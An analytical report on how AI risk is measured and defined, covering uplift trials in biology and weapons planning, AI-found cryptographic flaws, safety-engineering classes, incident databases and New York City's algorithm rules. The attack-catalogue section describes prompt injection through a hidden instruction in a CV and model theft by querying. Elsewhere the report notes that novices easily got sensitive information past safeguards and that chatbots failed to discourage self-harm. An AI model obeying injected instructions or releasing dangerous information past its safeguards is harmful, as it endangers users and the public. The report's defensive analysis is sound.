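Researchers have tried to measure what AI adds directly, by giving some people AI and others only the internet. They often call the result "uplift", which in safety research means an increase in what people can do because they have AI, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026). The internet-only group provides a pre-AI baseline, but such a group is becoming difficult to arrange now that search engines offer AI answers.

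*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the most realistic of the recent trials, which took place in a laboratory. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with or without language models. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they attempted five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus. They received training only in safety and in how to use a language model, and had to work out for themselves which materials they needed. The models ran without the usual filters against dangerous requests.

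Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. A difference of one person is too small to show much, so the researchers also pooled the results of all the tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have hindered people slightly or helped them considerably, but it is unlikely to have tripled their success rate. People with AI did tend to get further before failing, with a higher completion rate than the other group on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps.

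The results were very different for tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours allowed for some of them. Answers were about four times as accurate when the novices had language models. Experts had attempted four of the question sets without AI, and novices with AI beat them on three, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting full use out of the models. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty in obtaining sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

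The largest trial falls between the two. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested an unreleased Amazon model on 527 people with a little scientific education. The participants only wrote plans for imaginary attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One group worked without the model, another had it from the start, and a third wrote a plan without it and then revised the plan with it. Experts graded the plans without knowing which had involved the model.

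Gupta and colleagues decided in advance to count an improvement as material only if it was statistically reliable, amounted to at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appeared both in plans written from scratch and in revised ones. The improvement met these criteria for only one of the four kinds of weapon. Amazon then retrained the model and strengthened its filters, and on a repeat of the test the improvement fell below the threshold.

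| Trial | Participants | Task | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Eight weeks of laboratory work | No clear difference in completion; perhaps a modest benefit |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Biology problems on a computer | About four times as accurate |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 | Written plans that experts graded | Material improvement in one of four fields, before retraining |

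The Amazon trial shows that looking at a model's answers without a comparison group can be misleading. The experts judged that 19% to 69% of the plans written with the model, depending on the field, contained expert-quality instruction. But in three of the four fields, people with the model did not do materially better than people with a search engine.

AI helps much more on a computer than in a laboratory, partly because laboratory work depends on manual skills that are hard to learn from text. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most useful resource. The models also made mistakes, such as recommending the wrong materials. Another reason is that an attack succeeds only if every step does. If an attack requires five independent steps and a novice has a 40% chance of managing each, the chance of managing all five is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. A model that raises one of these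 chances to 80% only doubles the total, to about 2%. If one step is practically impossible for a novice, even perfect advice on the other four adds almost nothing.

The trials are therefore decent evidence that good answers on a computer do not translate directly into successful attacks. Because the laboratory and computer trials used models from 2025, and AI has improved enormously since, they are poor evidence about the most capable models of December 2026. They also tested novices, as most such work does, and a model that barely helps a novice may help an expert a great deal.

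### Cryptographic weaknesses that reviewers had missed

Some of the clearest evidence that AI adds something new comes from work without a control group. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a mathematical method for checking who sent a message. Its designers entered it in a US government competition for schemes that would withstand quantum computers, and it survived two rounds of expert review over two years. In July 2026, Anthropic published an attack on HAWK that one of its researchers had developed with Claude Mythos Preview in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000.

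Experts had thought recovering a secret key for the smallest version of HAWK would take about 2⁶⁴ operations. The new attack takes about 2³⁸, or 67 million times fewer. It relies on a hidden symmetry in the mathematical structure behind the scheme. Researchers had already proved that such a symmetry would make an attack possible, but nobody had established whether an attacker could find one. The larger versions of HAWK are still impractical to break, and no system in use relied on the scheme.

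This threat fails the replacement test. The model used ordinary mathematical software that HAWK's reviewers also had throughout, but neither the software alone nor the reviewers using it had produced the attack. The reviewers might have found it eventually, as people have broken other candidates in such competitions, including SIKE, which was broken in an hour on a laptop. The evidence for marginal risk is mainly the cost and expertise required, since the researcher who worked with Claude was not a specialist in this branch of cryptography.

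Outsiders can also confirm the result easily. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that anyone can run the code against a weaker version of HAWK and see whether it recovers the keys. Anthropic's other main result is much harder to check. It makes an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data, 200 to 800 times faster. Nobody can run this attack because it would need about 2¹⁰⁵ encrypted messages. Two Anthropic researchers spent nearly a month convincing themselves that the method was correct.

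On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each company's researchers had independently discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that internet security relies on, while they were testing unreleased models. The flaws lie in the underlying mathematics. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods. They do not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public.

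In a threat model, the source would be a government or criminal group with a similarly capable AI model, and the victims could be almost anyone who uses the internet. The harm could be very severe. Outsiders can't estimate its likelihood, because they don't know which algorithms are affected or how much work an attack would take. The baseline is also hard to set, because the weaknesses have always existed and a mathematician at an intelligence agency may have found them years ago without telling anyone. AI adds the chance that more people will find them, and find them sooner.

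The main safeguard is to switch to newer encryption standards, which rest on different mathematics. The two companies plan to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027. This would protect their data equally well whether an AI or a human mathematician devised the attack. The other measures are specific to AI, such as preventing the companies' models from helping customers develop new attacks. A government that wanted to reduce this risk would therefore need to define AI for some of its rules, but not for the most important one, on encryption standards.

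### How safety engineers sort AI

Engineers who design safety equipment faced the same problem, because their standards assume that someone can specify what a program should do and verify that it does. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission addressed this in a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards reproduced unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. It sorts AI technology into three classes, according to whether engineers can apply existing safety standards to it.

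| Class | Do existing standards work? | Likely example |
|---|---|---|
| I | Yes | A simple formula whose weights an engineer set by hand |
| II | Partly, but engineers can fill the gap with additional methods | A neural network whose important failures they can test for and control |
| III | No, and nobody knows an adequate substitute | A neural network too complex for that |

The report's notion of AI is broad enough to include simple formulas with weights that people chose. That breadth would make a law over-inclusive, but it is not a problem in a threat analysis, because a simple formula falls into Class I and engineers treat it like any other software. One product can contain components from several classes. For example, the libraries that carry out a neural network's arithmetic are ordinary code that engineers can review line by line, so they belong in Class I even if the network does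 not.

The treatment also depends on what the technology does. A factory press, for example, might have a camera and a neural network that stops the press when it recognises a hand. The network makes a safety decision by itself, so it falls under the most demanding level of use. If the network is in Class III, engineers have no accepted way to show that it is safe enough. If it instead only counts finished parts, and engineers isolate it so that it can't affect the emergency stop, existing methods are sufficient whatever its class.

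The classes apply only to physical injury and damage to property or the environment, so they don't cover a benefits office, but the idea would still be useful there. The clerk's formula would be in Class I and the language model in Class II or III. The regression's weights came from data, but the report allows engineers to treat a learned model as Class I if they can analyse and verify what it learned. For the regression to qualify, somebody at the office would have to find out whether people who move house really do receive more overpayments. The EU's definition of AI depends on where the numbers came from, while engineers care more about whether anyone has been able to check them, which is closer to what a claimant needs.

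The classes have two weaknesses as a basis for law. A technology leaves Class III when somebody invents a way to verify it, so its legal status could change without any change to the product. Competent engineers might also disagree about whether the available tests are good enough.

### Two kinds of attack on one program

Security specialists make a similar distinction when they list ways to attack a system. MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on machine learning that is separate from the long-established lists of ordinary software flaws. Kapoor and colleagues describe ATLAS as a threat matrix. The ISO/IEC report also puts attacks on AI models under their own heading.

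A hiring program that uses a language model can be attacked through an ordinary software flaw or through the model itself. If a thief steals applicants' files because the company forgot to update its web server, installing the update fixes the flaw, just as it would if the server held only a spreadsheet. If an applicant hides an instruction to the model in her CV, the company has no faulty line of code to correct. It has to test the program with CVs that contain such instructions and restrict what the program is allowed to do.

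A thief can get a working version of the hiring model through different kinds of attack, so what was stolen doesn't show which kind took place. One thief might copy the file from a badly protected server, which is ordinary computer theft. Another might send the model thousands of invented CVs and train an imitation on its scores. A better password would stop the first thief but not the second, who needs only a customer's account. Limits on how many CVs an account may submit would hinder the second thief, but they aren't needed to protect a conventional database of files.

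These catalogues are useful because each entry leads to a particular defence. They are less useful for accidental harms because they begin with an attacker, and the hiring program that deducts points for parental leave does harm without one.

### Analysis by property

An analyst could use the classes and catalogues to assess risk without deciding what AI is. The analyst would identify the properties that make a program dangerous and match each one to a safeguard. Five properties cover most of the threats people associate with AI.

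| Property | What the analyst asks | Could the clerk's spreadsheet have it? | Matching safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | How much does it do before a person can intervene? | Yes, if it stops payments by itself | A person with the time and authority to stop it |
| Scale | How many people does one error affect? | Yes | A trial on a few cases before wider use |
| Opacity | Can anyone find out why it produced a result? | To claimants, if the office keeps the formula secret, but not to the office | Published rules, or tests where nobody can read the rules |
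| Generality | How many different tasks can it do? | No | Limits on use, and tests for misuse |
| Adaptation | Does its behaviour change after testing? | Hardly | Repeated tests and a record of changes |

Autonomy and scale depend mostly on how an organisation uses a program, while opacity and generality depend more on the program itself. An analyst who asked only whether a program was AI would have overlooked several of the benefit and scoring scandals. The same analyst might spend weeks on an opaque, general language model that only drafts letters, which a caseworker reads in full and rewrites before a claimant sees them.

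These properties are also why the trials and the cryptography findings matter. A regression trained on benefits cases can't advise a novice in a laboratory or search for symmetries in a signature scheme, even if it affects many claimants. Generality makes those threats possible, and autonomy increases them when a model can work for days with little supervision.

Each property is harder to judge than its name suggests. The Bureau of Indian Standards cautions that even decision trees, which people usually consider easy to read, can become too complex to understand in practice. A human supervisor can also make things worse. In the report's example, a self-driving car slows down for black ice, and a driver who can't see the ice takes over because the car seems too cautious. The human intervention that an analyst might have listed as a safeguard then causes the accident.

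Changing behaviour is also difficult to assess, because a change can be a fault or a repair. A fraud model that never changes becomes less accurate as criminals change their methods, but one that keeps learning may come to behave differently from the version its developers tested. The ISO/IEC report permits learning during use only where the technology can't affect a safety function, which is reasonable for a factory press but would rule out many useful fraud detectors.

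Lawmakers could attach duties to these properties instead of to AI. They might require anyone who uses a program to stop benefits automatically to test it on past cases, and anyone who offers a highly general model to test whether it can help with weapons. Because generality is a matter of degree, the rule on general models would need a boundary, most likely a compute threshold.

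## Which incidents and risks get counted as AI

Analysts usually estimate how likely a harm is by starting with how often it has already happened. For AI, they consult an incident database, so the count depends on what the people who run it chose to include. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 Max airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after a flight control program repeatedly pushed their noses down because of faulty sensor readings. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) mentions the crashes as a harm involving "an algorithmic system". Engineers had written the program's rules themselves, so an analyst would include the 346 deaths in a count of harms from all algorithms but not in one limited to machine learning.

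The best-known public databases differ greatly in size. By mid-2026 the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents, according to Mengesha, Owen and colleagues in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (2026). The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor held 9,218, plus 5,312 "hazards", events that could plausibly have led to an incident. The AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository (AIAAIC) had 1,009 incidents and 411 issues in September 2024, according to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025).

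Much of the difference comes from how each database collects and counts reports, rather than how it defines AI. The OECD's monitor uses language models to sort clusters of news articles, and articles about one event that appear more than four days apart can become separate entries. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 entries for 2025, but only three cases remained after they removed duplicates and general stories about the trend. The AI Incident Database relies on people to submit reports and editors to check them. Its count depends partly on what 123 named contributors read, because they have made 84% of the submissions.

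Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026, *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*) drew on all three databases to study harm to children. Of their 1,331 incidents, 1,143 came from the OECD's monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. They removed duplicates, so the figures don't show everything each database held on the subject, but the number of incidents a study finds clearly depends heavily on which database it uses.

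### What each record admits

The AI Incident Database collects any "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system played an important part. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to count "machine capabilities commonly associated with human intelligence", such as prediction and classification, as AI. That would include the benefits office's regression, and perhaps a points system written by an expert. Editors then ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. If a company's AI project leaks staff records because someone set the wrong access permissions, editors leave the leak out because no AI caused it.

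In the AI Incident Database, a near miss counts only if something outside the system prevented the harm. Editors can record a case in which a bank clerk stops a father from sending money to a criminal who has cloned his daughter's voice, but they usually leave out a robot that detects its own fault and shuts down. The editors acknowledge that no clear line separates algorithms from intelligence, so they use "adaptive criteria", rules that they extend as new cases arrive.

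AIAAIC avoids that problem by covering incidents and controversies "driven by and relating to AI, algorithms, and automation". Robodebt is within that scope whether or not dividing by 26 is AI. AIAAIC is stricter about what kind of event counts as an incident. Its definition, quoted in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), requires something sudden that becomes public as "a disruption, loss, emergency, or crisis". A formula that underpays people unnoticed for years fits this definition less well than a crash does.

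For the OECD, an AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to a listed harm. beSpacific, a research blog, reproduces the list:

- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

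The words "or indirectly" exclude very little, so which incidents count depends mostly on the term "AI system", whose meaning depends on the disputed word "infers". The OECD's May 2024 paper *Defining AI incidents and related terms* also lets governments decide which incidents they want to address. The OECD has since produced a common reporting framework, which countries can adapt to their own laws and policies. Two countries could therefore file the same kind of report but count different programs as AI.

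The EU's AI Act creates a legal duty to report serious incidents. An incident is serious if an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers of high-risk systems report to national authorities, and providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk report to the Commission's AI Office. The duty for high-risk systems can have little effect until the postponed rules for them apply. Mengesha and colleagues write that nobody has to combine or publish the reports, and that the definition leaves out many harms that most people would call serious.

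| Record | Technology | Event | Latest size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Abilities associated with human intelligence | Alleged harm or near harm | 1,460 incidents (2026) |
| AIAAIC | AI, algorithms and automation | Public disruption, loss, emergency or crisis | 1,009 incidents and 411 issues (2024) |
| OECD monitor | AI systems | Listed harm, or a hazard that could lead to one | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards (2026) |
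| EU AI Act | High-risk AI systems and models with systemic risk | Listed harm, mostly serious | No public database |

### Georgetown's tests

Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tried to make such counts comparable. Hoffmann and Frase describe a framework in which an AI harm needs four elements: an entity, such as a person or a company; a harm or risk of harm that the entity experienced; an AI system; and a direct link between the system's behaviour and that harm or risk.

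The framework deliberately leaves AI undefined. Hoffmann and Frase explain that academic definitions tend to depend on how a system works, which news reports often don't mention, so each group of researchers must choose a definition that suits its question. When CSET applied the framework to the AI Incident Database, its coders had to say whether each incident involved an AI system. The instructions in the database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* tell them to choose "maybe" when they find it hard to distinguish AI from an automated system or one that follows experts' rules.

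Coders judge harm without considering whether AI was involved. Even scraped skin counts as tangible harm. Intangible harm caused more disagreement. In 2020 an automatic camera at a Scottish football match kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball, so viewers missed much of the game. Some people would call this an inconvenience, while others might say the fans or the referee suffered distress. For its own coding, CSET limited intangible harm to harmful content, discrimination, and violations of rights or democratic norms.

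A harm passes the direct-link test only if the AI's own behaviour contributed to it. In 2017 a driverless metro train in Delhi hit a wall because staff had not set its brakes after maintenance. The train used AI, but Hoffmann and Frase don't count the crash as an AI harm. In 2018 a self-driving Uber hit and killed a pedestrian in Arizona. They count that death as an AI harm because the car's model had trouble recognising people who crossed the road away from a crossing.

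CSET coded nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024. Two people classified each incident independently before a colleague reviewed the result. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* compare all the coded incidents with those that met the full definition of AI harm. The table lists the eight largest sectors, and an incident can belong to more than one.

| Sector | All coded incidents | Met the definition | Share |
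|---|---|---|---|
| Information and communication | 82 | 59 | 72% |
| Arts, entertainment and recreation | 35 | 19 | 54% |
| Transport and storage | 28 | 21 | 75% |
| Wholesale and retail | 20 | 13 | 65% |
| Law enforcement | 16 | 14 | 88% |
| Education | 15 | 6 | 40% |
| Health and social work | 15 | 7 | 47% |
| Public administration | 13 | 9 | 69% |

The full set has 16 incidents in law enforcement and 15 in education, but only 14 and 6 remain after the tests. A ministry deciding where to send inspectors might choose differently depending on which counts it used. The sector figures don't show whether an incident failed because it lacked AI, harm or a link between the two. CSET did not choose these incidents at random, so the percentages may not hold for the rest of the database.

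### One crash under every rule

Suppose a driver switches on a cruise control that uses radar to keep a set distance from the car ahead. Engineers wrote its rules, one of which makes it ignore stationary objects at high speed because it would otherwise brake for road signs. The driver is looking at a phone as the car approaches a lorry that has broken down in the lane. The car does not slow down, and the driver dies.

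In a second version, the car has a camera and a neural network trained on millions of pictures to recognise vehicles. The network fails to recognise the lorry, with the same result.

| Rule | Radar with written rules | Camera with a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Probably counts | Counts |
| AIAAIC | Counts | Counts |
| OECD definition | Disputed, probably doesn't count | Counts |
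| EU serious incident report | Not required | Not required |
| Georgetown framework, as CSET applied it | "Maybe" | Counts |

Editors of the AI Incident Database could reasonably treat telling a car from a road sign as perception. They count failures to act as well as actions, so the missing brake signal would be enough for the crash to count if they thought the driver would otherwise have been watching the road. AIAAIC covers any kind of automation. The OECD's definition is harder to apply to the radar because people wrote all the radar's rules. The OECD's incident monitor may still include the crash, since its language model works from news articles and a journalist may have called the car "self-driving".

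A death is serious enough to be reported under the EU's AI Act, but the Act leaves cars almost entirely to vehicle approval law, so its duty to report would not apply even if the car used a neural network. A regulator who relied on the Act's reports to count deaths caused by AI in Europe would therefore miss those involving cars, one of the most obvious sources.

CSET's coders would find a death, a victim and a direct link in both versions, and would be unsure only about whether the radar was AI. If the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator, there would be no direct link, as in Delhi. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) refers to dozens of incidents with "AI-enabled cars", mostly without separating simple driver assistance from more advanced kinds.

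American road safety regulators avoid having to decide what counts as AI by requiring manufacturers to report certain crashes according to the car's level of automation, starting with systems that both steer and control speed. Cruise control only controls speed, so a crash involving it would not be reportable, and an investigator could establish that from the car's specification. Mengesha and colleagues put crash filings of this kind in their strongest class of evidence.

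### A list of risks instead of events

The MIT AI Risk Repository lists risks that people have warned about, whether or not they have happened. By March 2026, it contained 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, *The AI risk repository*, 2026). The first release had just over 700 (OODA Loop, *MIT releases comprehensive database of AI risks*). In December 2025, the researchers added nine frameworks and about 200 risk categories (MIT AI Risk Initiative, *Repository Update*, 2025). The total grows when people publish more frameworks, so an increase doesn't show that AI has become more dangerous.

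The researchers sort each risk by whether a human or an AI causes it, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it arises before or after deployment. A criminal's use of voice cloning would be classed as human, intentional and after deployment. If a benefits office trains its regression model on files biased by caseworkers' old habits, the cause is human, unintentional and before deployment.

The finished regression is harder to classify. When it wrongly stops a payment, the cause could be the AI that produced the score or the person who chose 0.8 as the cut-off. The clerk's formula raises the same problem if it counts as AI.

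A second classification, in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, divides the risks into seven domains and 24 narrower groups. The domains include discrimination, privacy and misinformation. Some of the risks are specific to AI, but many, such as leaks of personal data, are not.

The repository includes any risk that appears in a framework about AI, so it doesn't need to separate the risks AI adds from those that ordinary algorithms also pose. It works well as a checklist for spotting dangers that might be overlooked. But its 1,725 entries are not a count of the dangers AI adds, and some probably overlap, since Slattery and colleagues note that frameworks often describe the same concern in different words.

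### The case for broad records

People who record an incident soon after it happens seldom know what kind of program was involved. Lawyers may need years to get access to the code, as they did with Horizon. If editors waited for proof of machine learning, they would miss many cases and learn about the rest too late.

The technique a system uses may also have little to do with the harm. In 2025 a weapons detection system at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. Jiao and colleagues, who describe the case, attribute its severity to the procedure around the system, which had no step for a person to confirm the alarm. A faulty metal detector could have led to the same outcome. Across the cases they collected, harm to children appeared more often with misuse, poor governance or an unsuitable setting than with a defect in the model.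 They call their coding of causes provisional because their coders often disagreed.

Broad records also let people compare failures across techniques. Hoffmann describes voice recognition software that flagged 97% of the recordings from an English test taken by immigrants to Britain. Two staff members had to agree before a result was invalidated, and they still invalidated more than half of the flagged tests. The government cancelled thousands of visas. Michigan's MiDAS followed written rules, yet its fraud findings were also often wrong when staff had taken part. Seeing both cases would lead someone to look harder at the reviewers, whereas the machine learning case alone might lead them to blame the voice model.

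Hoffmann concludes that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with a model's capabilities. The many incidents involving specialised systems support this, but the report doesn't measure capability, and journalists' choices affect which incidents enter the database. People who want special rules for the most capable models also worry mainly about disasters that have not happened yet, and past incidents are weak evidence about those.

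### The case for narrow records

A count of AI incidents can track a trend only if it keeps measuring the same thing. The AI Incident Database had more than 750 incidents when *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) appeared, and it now has about twice as many. Some of the increase must come from wider use of AI, and some may come from more press attention or changes in the editors' rules.

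Mengesha and colleagues show how a narrow question can separate these explanations. They estimated how many conversations Americans had with chatbots seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and in how many of those the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it.

- 2024: 2.4 million harmful conversations out of 4 million, or 60%
- 2025: 4 million harmful conversations out of 12 million, or 33%

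The number of harmful conversations rose by two-thirds while the rate fell by almost half. Chatbots would have appeared to be getting worse in a database that recorded only the harm. The estimates are rough because the researchers applied OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every chatbot. They gave only a 59% probability to their conclusion that use was rising while the rate of harm fell. They could attempt the calculation because data existed on how many people use chatbots. Nobody could estimate how often people encounter "AI, algorithms, and automation", so a rate for AIAAIC's whole collection would mean little.

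Limiting a database to AI incidents also helps analysts estimate marginal risk, since they can't compare AI with ordinary software if both are in the same total. But they also need a record of ordinary software failures, which such a database doesn't provide.

It is probably better to collect a broad range of incidents and then count only the kinds relevant to each question. If editors recorded the technique behind each incident, one researcher could study all incidents of wrongful benefit debt and another could study only those involving language models. CSET's coding form had a field for this, with suggested answers including "rules", "neural networks" and "unclear".

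The work is slow, however, and CSET stopped after two years. By then it had coded a number of incidents equal to about a fifth of the database's current total. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to rate the severity of the database's incidents in 13 categories of harm, some of which come from CSET. A language model can process news reports faster than a human coder, but it can't identify a technique that a report doesn't mention.

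Hoffmann would solve this with a mandatory reporting system that collects details about the technology involved. But a company that doesn't regard its scoring formula as AI would have no reason to send in a report.

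## Whether the line can be applied in practice, and which errors cost more

New York City has tried since 2018 to find out which automated decision systems its agencies use, and since 2023 to regulate the software that employers use to choose staff. In both cases, the organisation that runs a program decides whether the definition covers it, and few people check that decision.

### The task force and the spreadsheets

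New York City's task force on automated decision systems, which never agreed on what those systems were, came out of a much stronger proposal. In August 2017, council member James Vacca introduced a bill to make agencies publish the source code of programs they used to target services, impose penalties or direct policing. The bill would also have let members of the public test the programs. City officials objected that this would create security risks and help people game the systems, according to AI Now Institute's *Confronting Black Boxes* (2019), which gives the campaigners' account. One later draft would have required the mayor to publish a list of all such systems and their purposes. The council dropped that requirement too, and the bill it passed 47–0 in December 2017 only created the task force.

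New York City's law defined automated decision systems as "computerized implementations of algorithms" that agencies use to make decisions or help make them. The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) noted in its final report that this definition arguably covers adding up figures with a spreadsheet formula, and might cover an internet search. Some members wanted to keep the definition broad so that it included every relevant program. Others thought a broad definition would distract the city from the programs that had worried the council and make any recommendation impossible to carry out. The members considered alternatives for months without agreeing on one.

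The task force also had very few systems to examine. At a council hearing in April 2019, its chairs said the city did not plan to give the task force a list of the systems in use, and admitted that members had not yet reviewed any. Some members thought they could not write sensible criteria without examples. Others replied that so broad a definition made examples hard to pick, and that lawyers would have to clear each one first. The task force eventually reviewed four systems, from the transport, police, education and fire departments.

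A definition broad enough to cover spreadsheets did cause problems, but it has probably been blamed too much. In MuckRock's *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps*, a task force member from outside government rejects the idea that a broad definition was the obstacle. In this member's view, a spreadsheet could qualify, depending on its purpose.

AI Now, which had a representative on the task force, suggested a way to do this. Agencies would keep a public list of covered and excluded systems, with reasons, and anyone could challenge an exclusion. Agencies could exclude whole categories at once, such as short-lived Excel formulas that do not inform significant policy decisions. A formula that cut disabled people's care, as Idaho's did, would still be covered. Officials would still argue about which decisions are significant, but they would have to do so in public.

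The task force stopped looking for a definition. Its November 2019 report instead recommended that the city prioritize tools by factors such as whether they use machine learning or personal information, how easy they are to explain, and how serious and lasting their effects are, but it set no threshold. The city said that 19 of the 20 members supported the recommendations, according to PoliticsNY's *Governing by Algorithms* (2019), though some former members wished they had achieved more. The mayor created the post of algorithms officer the day the report came out.

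### What the agencies disclosed

The task force's chair, Jeff Thamkittikasem, became acting algorithms officer and published the first list of tools a year later. *Summary of Agency Compliance Reporting* (Thamkittikasem, 2020) counted a tool only if it relied on complex data analysis, supported an agency's decisions and materially affected the public. Basic calculators did not qualify. Of the qualifying tools, agencies had to report only the high-priority ones, meaning those that used AI or machine learning or handled information identifying individuals, and they reported 16.

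One of the 16 rates teachers by a weighted average of evaluators' marks for their classroom practice. A spreadsheet could do that, and few people would call it complex data analysis. But the ratings affect teachers' tenure and pay, so the education department was right to list it. Another agency could have read the same criteria and left out a similar program.

A city law has required yearly reports since 2022. It exempts tools for internal management, such as ordering office supplies, if they do not materially affect the public, in wording that BetaNYC (2021) quotes. NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026) sets out three criteria, all of which a tool must meet:

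- It uses machine learning, AI, predictive analytics or a similar method of data analysis.
- It makes or assists decisions about policies and how to carry them out.
- Those decisions materially affect the public's rights, benefits, safety or interests.

A regression that scores benefits claims would meet all three criteria, but a clerk's formula that stops payments would probably fail the first. The city has therefore settled the argument over spreadsheets by excluding most of them.

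New York City's list of tools has grown every year, from 21 for 2021 to 31, 46, 55 and then 86 for 2025. The 56% increase in 2025 may reflect greater use, fuller reporting or both. Of the 58 agencies that took part that year, 39 reported no tools. One of them, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, had listed a route-planning program for inspectors in 2020. It may have stopped using the program or decided that it no longer qualified, but the list doesn't show which.

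At a council hearing in October 2024, an official from the city's technology office said that agencies had achieved "100% compliance" in all four years of reporting (citymeetings.nyc, *Q&A on agency compliance and changes in reporting methodology*, 2024). But the office had no way to verify every agency's submission independently (citymeetings.nyc, *Q&A on OTI's role in ensuring agency compliance and accuracy of reports*, 2024), so although every agency had sent in a return, nobody knew how many were complete.

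The early reports gave both the number of tools each agency had identified and the number it had to report. In 2020 the two numbers were equal for every agency, so either the agencies had no lower-priority tools or they did not look for them. The city has since stopped publishing the number of tools identified.

The state comptroller found in 2026 that New York City still had no complete inventory of its AI tools and no formal process for handling public concerns about them. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) adds that the city was due to open an Office of Algorithmic Accountability by June to assess agencies' tools and take complaints. By August, the city had budgeted for six posts but had announced nothing more.

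### A hiring law that employers apply to themselves

New York City's Local Law 144 applies mainly to private employers and carries fines. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an employer may use an "automated employment decision tool" only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has published the results and notified applicants. The audit compares how the tool treats applicants of different sexes and ethnic groups.

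The definition combines a technical test with a test of how the employer uses the result. The tool must use machine learning or similar techniques to produce a simplified output, such as a score or ranking. It must also "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. Under the city's rules, it does so in any of three situations:

- The employer relies on the output alone.
- The output carries more weight than any other criterion.
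- The employer uses the output to overrule conclusions that people reached from other evidence.

Suppose an employer combines a software score, an interview mark and a reference mark, weighting them at 40%, 30% and 30%. The law applies because the software score has the greatest weight. If the employer weights all three equally, the law probably doesn't apply, because the score no longer outweighs the others. An applicant with a software score of 64 and marks of 80 for the interview and references would total 73.6 under the first system and 74.7 under the second. The software has almost as much influence as before, but the employer probably no longer has to have it audited.

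Employers also decide for themselves which situation they are in, as Consumer Reports' *New Research* points out. The main study of the law, *Null Compliance* (2024), investigated how many employers had published audits. The researchers drew 391 employers at random from a list of 511, most of which had hired recent Cornell University graduates. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the employers' websites and job advertisements as an applicant might, for up to half an hour per employer. The researchers checked what the students found and wrote to the employers to ask whether the searches had missed anything.

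Researchers found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13, but only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers with openings in New York at the time, 14 had published audits and 12 notices. The sample leans towards graduate jobs, so the rates could differ for shops or warehouses.

An outsider who finds nothing can't tell whether the employer had to publish anything, so the researchers call the situation "null compliance" and warn against concluding that 95% of employers broke the law. They give seven possible reasons for an employer's silence, and the right-hand column below adds what each would probably mean in law.

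| Reason for silence | Breach? |
|---|---|
| It uses no such tool | No |
| It has never heard of the law | Yes, if its tool is covered |
| It has decided that its tool is not covered | Only if it is wrong |
| It is still looking or waiting for an auditor | Yes, if it already uses the tool |
| It had an audit but is keeping the results private | Yes |
| It sends the notice to applicants by email or post | No, as far as the notice is concerned |
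| It published the documents where few people would look | Arguable |

Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' letters, 23 replied that the law did not apply to them. Some may have been right. One company used such tools but had stopped using them for New York jobs, so it complied with the law without publishing anything. Another published an audit and argued in a long disclaimer that the law did not cover its tool.

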